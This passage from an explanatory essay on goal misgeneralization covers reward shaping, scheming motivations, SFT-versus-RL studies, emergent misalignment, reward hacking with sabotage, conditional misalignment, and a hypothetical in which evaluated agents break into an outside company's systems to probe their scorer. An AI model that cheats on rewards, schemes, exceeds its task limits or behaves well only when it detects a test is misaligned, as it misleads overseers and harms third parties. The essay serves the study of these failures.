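where γ is the discount. This is called potential-based shaping, and designers use it to give agents hints along the way without changing what counts as success.

In a world with two states, A and B, the agent can stay or switch at each step. It earns 1 whenever a step ends in B and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. A has a potential of 0 and B has a potential of 20. "Value" below means the total discounted reward from making the move and acting optimally afterwards.

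| Move | Original reward | Added term | New reward | Original value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| A to B | 1 | 18 | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in B | 1 | −2 | −1 | 10 | −10 |
| B to A | 0 | −20 | −20 | 9 | −11 |

The best policy under the new reward is still to go to B and stay there, even though the reward penalizes the agent for every step it stays in B and so looks like a different goal. From either state, the better move is worth exactly 1 more than the other under both rewards.

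This is because the added terms cancel along any path. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount. Over an endless path, only −Φ(starting state) remains, which is the same for every policy. In episodes that end, the final state needs a potential of zero, or the agent could gain by choosing where to stop. The result holds however the environment responds to actions, so if both rewards keep the same form after training, we can't tell from an optimal agent's behaviour which one it has.

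Every choice of Φ gives another reward function, so infinitely many "goals" fit the same training behaviour here without posing any risk. Similarly, adding the same number to all of a classifier's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged. A useful count therefore includes only goals that call for different behaviour in deployment, weighted by how likely training is to produce them and how much harm the difference would do.

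The guarantee covers only optimal policies. If B has a potential of −5 instead, going from A to B gives a reward of −3.5, while staying in A still gives 0. An agent that plans far ahead will still go to B, but one that looks only one step ahead will stay in A. So two rewards can be equivalent for a perfect planner but make a limited one behave differently.

### What follows from an ambiguous environment

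*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines two terms that help separate harmless ambiguity from the dangerous kind. Let U be the training objective and Ũ some other goal. A training environment is ambiguous between them if U and Ũ have the same optimal policies under every distribution of situations used in training. Ũ substantially diverges from U if, under some distribution, every policy optimal for Ũ performs very badly as measured by U.

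The shaped reward in the two-state world meets only the definition of ambiguity, while the CoinRun proxy meets both definitions. If the coin is in the middle of the level and touching it ends the level, any agent that reaches the far end must have missed the coin.

Their lemma is that if an environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, and the training procedure may return *any* agent that is optimal for U in training, then it may return one that misgeneralizes its goal. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. This agent is also optimal for U throughout training because of the ambiguity, so the procedure may return it. Since U and Ũ diverge, the agent does very badly by U under some new distribution, while remaining fully capable of pursuing Ũ.

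The phrase "may return any" describes the developers' ignorance, not how often training would produce each agent. Friedl and colleagues call a procedure indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either, so the lemma's conclusion would hold even if training produced the misgeneralizing agent only once in a billion runs. If inductive bias rules that agent out, the assumption is false and the lemma doesn't apply. The lemma therefore shows that good training behaviour can't *guarantee* the intended goal, which is a much weaker claim than the counting argument's conclusion. The lemma also requires an exact tie, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem covers training sets with a few distinguishing levels.

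The lemma also doesn't show that agents are worse off than classifiers. Friedl and colleagues use it to study honesty, and one of their examples is a system that judges whether code is correct. Human engineers label all the training examples correctly. The system may learn to report whether code is correct or to predict what the engineers would say, and the two differ only on code whose faults the engineers would miss. This system is a classifier with an underspecified feature, and Friedl and colleagues explicitly extend their results to systems that aren't agents. The lemma doesn't require an agent to understand its training or hide anything.

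### Giving goals different weights

To predict which of the possible motivations training will probably produce, we need an account of how it selects among them. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) expect an AI to end up with motivations that cause behaviour which leads training to strengthen those motivations. If training rewards collecting coins, a desire for coins gains influence if it leads the model to collect them, while a desire to stand still loses influence, however many versions of it we can list.

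This leaves fewer candidates, but several kinds of motivation can still do equally well. An agent might want reward, or something else closely tied to being selected. It might be a schemer, which wants something that being selected would make possible. Or it might have a patchwork of drives that together produce well-rewarded behaviour, much like the tendencies that Turner expects rewards to reinforce. When such candidates are tied, the outcome on this account depends on the prior, meaning whatever makes some motivations easier for training to find. Simplicity and earlier training can both affect this. The weights therefore matter again here, but they now apply to the few kinds of motivation that survive selection instead of to every possible goal.

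How much the prior over goals matters depends on whether the goals earn exactly the same reward. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and argues that if each training step can halve the candidates, 100 steps of selection could offset this. Large training runs may have more than a million steps. But training can only select between motivations that lead to different scores. In a simple model, each round multiplies a motivation's influence in proportion to the reward it earns, and schemers earn 1% less because they spend time on their plans. Their 2¹⁰⁰ head start then disappears after about 6,900 rounds, but it would never shrink if they earned exactly as much as the others.

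The disagreement about counting is therefore partly about whether scheming reduces reward. Carlsmith thinks developers could make scheming lose more reward by putting models under time pressure, making them reason in a form people can read, and making real opportunities to defect hard to tell from traps. Until a model understands that developers are training it, a long-term goal gives it no reason to behave well for their benefit, and training will penalize that goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward. Varied training at that stage can still remove goals that training could no longer detect later.

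## Do the differences hold for language model agents?

The maze agents started with random weights and learned everything they knew about coins and cheese from rewards. An agent built on a language model, such as one that repairs software or looks things up for a user, has learned a great deal before its first reward, and people tell it in words what they want. Both differences could make its goal less ambiguous, but they also create new ways for training to go wrong.

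### Text, demonstrations and rewards

Developers usually train these agents in three stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on demonstrations, which pair requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining.

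Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning work much like classifier training. The text exists before the model does, and each next word is a label. Only the reinforcement learning stage resembles the training of a maze agent, because the model produces its own data and learns from scores. The two kinds of fine-tuning minimise these losses:

supervised: −E[log π(y | x)], with the response y taken from the demonstrations

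reinforcement: −E[A(x, y) · log π(y | x)], with y written by the model

Here x is the request, π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to response y, and A is the advantage. Reinforcement learning therefore changes both the source of the responses and how much each one counts. Developers can change only the source by sampling responses from the model, discarding the wrong ones and training on the rest. Each remaining response then works as a label, but the data are on-policy.

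### Goals given in words

Developers could not tell the CoinRun agent to get the coin. A language model's training text probably covers coins and the difference between fetching one and running to the end of a level, so a developer can name the intended goal. If the model reliably follows instructions, one sentence can settle an ambiguity that would otherwise require many altered levels. Training should also need less evidence, because it only has to connect the model's behaviour to a concept the model has already learned. This is a good reason to expect fewer simple mistakes like the one in CoinRun.

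But pretraining also supplies concepts of the proxies. A model pretrained on a lot of text about software has concepts of both a correct program and a program that passes the tests, and further training may easily make use of either one.

An instruction is just another part of the input. If it stays the same throughout training, a model that ignores it scores as well as one that follows it, so the training data don't determine whether the model will follow a different instruction later.

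### When the rule in the prompt changes

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama-3.2-Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model. ("SFT" is supervised fine-tuning and "RL" is reinforcement learning.) In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in the training prompt, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test prompt. In the other task, the model navigated city streets using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in testing. Two further tests kept the rules the same but changed either the city or the colour of the cards' suits.

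The team started both kinds of training from the same model, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning. The table gives success on the changed tasks in percent. (The second row counts single steps rather than whole routes.)

| What changed | At the start | After reinforcement learning | After more supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of the face cards | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Words for directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
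| Colour of the suits, shown as pictures | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| City, shown as photographs | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

More supervised training made the model worse at every changed task, and reinforcement learning made it better. Without the initial fine-tuning, however, the model wrote long, rambling answers and never improved under reinforcement learning. After too much fine-tuning, reinforcement learning could no longer repair the damage.

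Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of this failure to the prompts. They trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and always called the four moves up, down, left and right. One fine-tuned model solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none in which the prompt renamed the moves, for example by saying that 1 means up. They then tested it on puzzles where the prompt announced new names but only the old ones worked, and it solved 93% of them. The model had learned to solve Sokoban but to ignore the sentence about names, because the names never changed in training.

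When the team gave the moves four random names in every training example, success on the renamed puzzles rose from 0 to between 84% and 92%, and success in the inconsistent version fell to 0. This is the same remedy as moving the coin. An instruction resolves ambiguity only if training includes situations in which ignoring it leads to failure.

A reinforcement-trained version of the same model solved between 55% and 76% of the renamed puzzles. Supervised fine-tuning with varied names and written-out reasoning reached at least 97%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of supervised training, because the reasoning came from another model already trained on the task with reinforcement learning.

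### Whose answers does the model learn from?

Later studies also make the contrast less sharp. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 worked mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, the model had improved much more at mathematics than at other skills, as earlier researchers had found. After eight passes, its score on a set of graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. Several scores fell before they rose, so researchers who stopped training early could mistake unfinished training for a failure to generalize. The benefits didn't extend to safety. In their reasoning, the trained models sometimes justified answering harmful requests, for instance on the grounds that the answer was for educational purposes.

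Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, note that comparisons of reinforcement learning and supervised training often give the two methods different amounts of data. Their reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each mathematics question, whereas their basic supervised training used one correct answer. On reasoning tasks outside mathematics, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised training did less well. But when both methods used about 138,000 answers, supervised training caught up, even though about 98,000 of those answers were wrong. This may be because wrong answers still contain useful steps.

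Training on one answer per question produced better general reasoning when the answers came from the reinforcement-trained version of the same model than when they came from a larger model. With the larger dataset, the best mixture was 90% answers from the reinforcement-trained version and 10% from the larger model, and training on it beat reinforcement learning. So whether the model learns from rewards or labels seems to matter less here than whose answers it learns from.

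Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They used both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, each with many settings, to compare models that had become equally good at the new task. Reinforcement learning left the models' other abilities almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning often made those abilities substantially worse, especially when the new task was mathematics.

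To measure how far training had moved a model, they used the KL divergence between its original policy π₀ and its new policy π:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) · log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)], summed over responses y

The change in a model's response probabilities, averaged over requests from the new task, predicted how much the model forgot about other tasks. A simple curve based on this change accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image network. Measures of how much the weights had changed predicted forgetting much less accurately.

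The small network had to indicate whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same kind. The task was deliberately underspecified, since "2" and "4" were equally correct answers for a 4. Suppose that, shown a 4, the network initially gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "2" a probability of 0.1, and odd digits a total of 0.4. The nearest policy that is always correct keeps the ratio between the two even answers, giving them probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17. Its divergence from the original policy, KL(π ‖ π₀), is log(1/0.6), or about 0.5. If the labels always name "2", supervised training moves the network to a policy with a divergence of log(1/0.1), or about 2.3.

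Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy gradient converges to the policy nearest its starting point that earns full reward. But in the earlier example with three plans, small updates widened the common plan's lead instead of keeping the ratio, and training on mathematics problems can likewise narrow a model's range of solutions. Even so, reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model already gives, so the model will generally stay closer to its starting point than one trained to copy answers from elsewhere.

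Two further experiments support this explanation. On the chemistry questions, training on the model's own correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, behaved much like reinforcement learning, while a method that used outside answers and did penalise wrong ones behaved like supervised fine-tuning. When the team trained the small network on the labels that would change it least, it forgot less than under reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found more forgetting after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning, although in a simplified model supervised fine-tuning can cause less forgetting if the initial policy favours only one kind of response.

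If training prefers the nearest policy that earns the reward, the model's existing inclinations will often decide which of several equally rewarded policies it learns. This helps when earlier training has given it good inclinations. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that in one environment, reinforcement learning taught two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training to exploit users harmfully, while chat models of that size learned little or no such behaviour. The effect of safety training varied across environments, however. Bad inclinations can survive for the same reason, much as early attractions did in Brown and Young's maze agents.

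A model's behavior can also change greatly in rare situations even if the average change is small. Suppose a model used to refuse a certain kind of request 99% of the time and now refuses it 1% of the time. If one in 10,000 requests is of this kind, the reversal adds less than 0.0005 to the average divergence.

### Narrow training with broad effects

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a much less welcome kind of generalization, which the researchers first reported in early 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which each response contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code on more than 80% of held-out tasks. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. It asserted that AIs should enslave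 humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice. Such answers made up 20% of its responses to a selected set of questions, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this generalization emergent misalignment.

Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The responses were identical with and without the request, so the difference must come from the request. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the assistant seems to have.

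This is an unfamiliar kind of underspecification, in which the same 6,000 responses could have come from either an assistant that is helpful except when it writes code or one that is malicious in general. Training made the model somewhat more malicious in general, probably because pretraining had already taught it a lot about what people who do such things are like. A maze agent has no comparable knowledge of people, so in this respect pretraining widens the range of what a small dataset can teach.

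Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for a narrower solution to one such dataset. They didn't find one that fitted the data as well and was better aligned in general. They also found that the model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Both results suggest that inductive bias, including what the model had learned earlier, strongly influences the outcome.

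The training data doesn't have to look harmful. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* shows that fine-tuning on number sequences written by a misaligned model can cause misalignment, even after numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, are removed.

It is less clear that any of these models has acquired a goal. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and "non-goal-directed" and contrast it with goal misgeneralization. Praising Nazis and giving bad medical advice don't bring about a common outcome. The experiments also used supervised fine-tuning on supplied answers, so they can't show that on-policy data or rewards caused the problem.

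In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat in programming environments that the AI company Anthropic uses to train its own models, then trained it in those environments with reinforcement learning. The model learned to cheat, and it also became misaligned in ways that the training did not reward, including attempts at sabotage. Further training to behave well as a chat assistant worked in ordinary conversation, but some misalignment remained in other contexts. The experiment is closer to real training than the insecure-code one, though the added information made the cheating much easier to find.

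### The same behaviour under a different instruction

The control in which users asked for insecure code suggests a remedy, now called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts permitting the unwanted behaviour, such as exploiting flaws in the tests, and leave it out when people use the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model trained this way still learned to cheat, but the cheating led to much less misbehaviour in other situations.

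The update rule for labels suggests one reason why this might work. If the model would cheat with a probability of 0.01, a label that shows cheating pushes the logit for cheating up by 0.99, but if the instruction has already raised the probability to 0.8, the push is only 0.2. Because the instruction already explains most of the behaviour, less of it has to be learned as a change in the model's general character. Azarbal and colleagues did the reverse by removing the instruction that had encouraged special-casing.

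Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that the remedy can hide misalignment as well as prevent it. After inoculation, their models behaved well on the standard questions, but could give broadly misaligned answers when prompted with the inoculating instruction or with harmless instructions of a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. On-policy training examples and written reasoning both reduced the problem without eliminating it. This is encouraging for reinforcement learning, which commonly includes both.

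Diluting harmful data with harmless data produced the same pattern. In one experiment, 20% of the training recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When asked for something to relieve boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time.

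In another, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. With only 20% insecure code, an instruction to format the answer like code raised the rate to 22.3%. Cues about code could also bring out misalignment after the model was fine-tuned on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good conversations.

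The data don't determine what sort of assistant would behave in this way or when the model should be that assistant. An added instruction helps with the first question, but the second may still depend on whatever cues are present. A model that is hostile only when a prompt mentions fish is relying on context much as a classifier relies on trees to recognise birds. Developers can expose either problem only if they think to vary the right cue.

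### What would a break-in during an evaluation show about an agent's goal?

Suppose hundreds of copies of an agent take part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and most of them help break into an outside company's systems. Their messages suggest that they mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Reinforcement learning might have given the agents a goal of scoring well, since understanding the scorer is useful in almost any environment that gives a reward. But in an evaluation, working out what counts as success is also part of the task, so the agents may instead have pursued their assigned task without respecting its limits. That would still be a bad failure, but such an agent could stop attending to the scorer as soon as someone gave it different work.

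The number of agents involved wouldn't by itself show that they shared a motive. If the copies could exchange messages, one agent's idea could have spread to hundreds of others, so their actions wouldn't count as independent repetitions. Long tasks can also make agents less consistent, and an agent that joined late may have been responding to the conversation more than pursuing an aim of its own.

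Researchers could separate these explanations by rerunning the agents in a sealed simulation, alone and with different instructions. If an agent still tries to find out how it is scored when the task has no score, or after being clearly told that the score doesn't matter, a lasting goal becomes more plausible. If it stops when the instructions change, it was probably taking its task too far. If agents running alone rarely start such an attack, communication between them played a large part.

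Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes such tests harder to interpret. An agent might behave well in the simulation only because it recognises it as one, so good behaviour there would be weaker evidence than bad behaviour.
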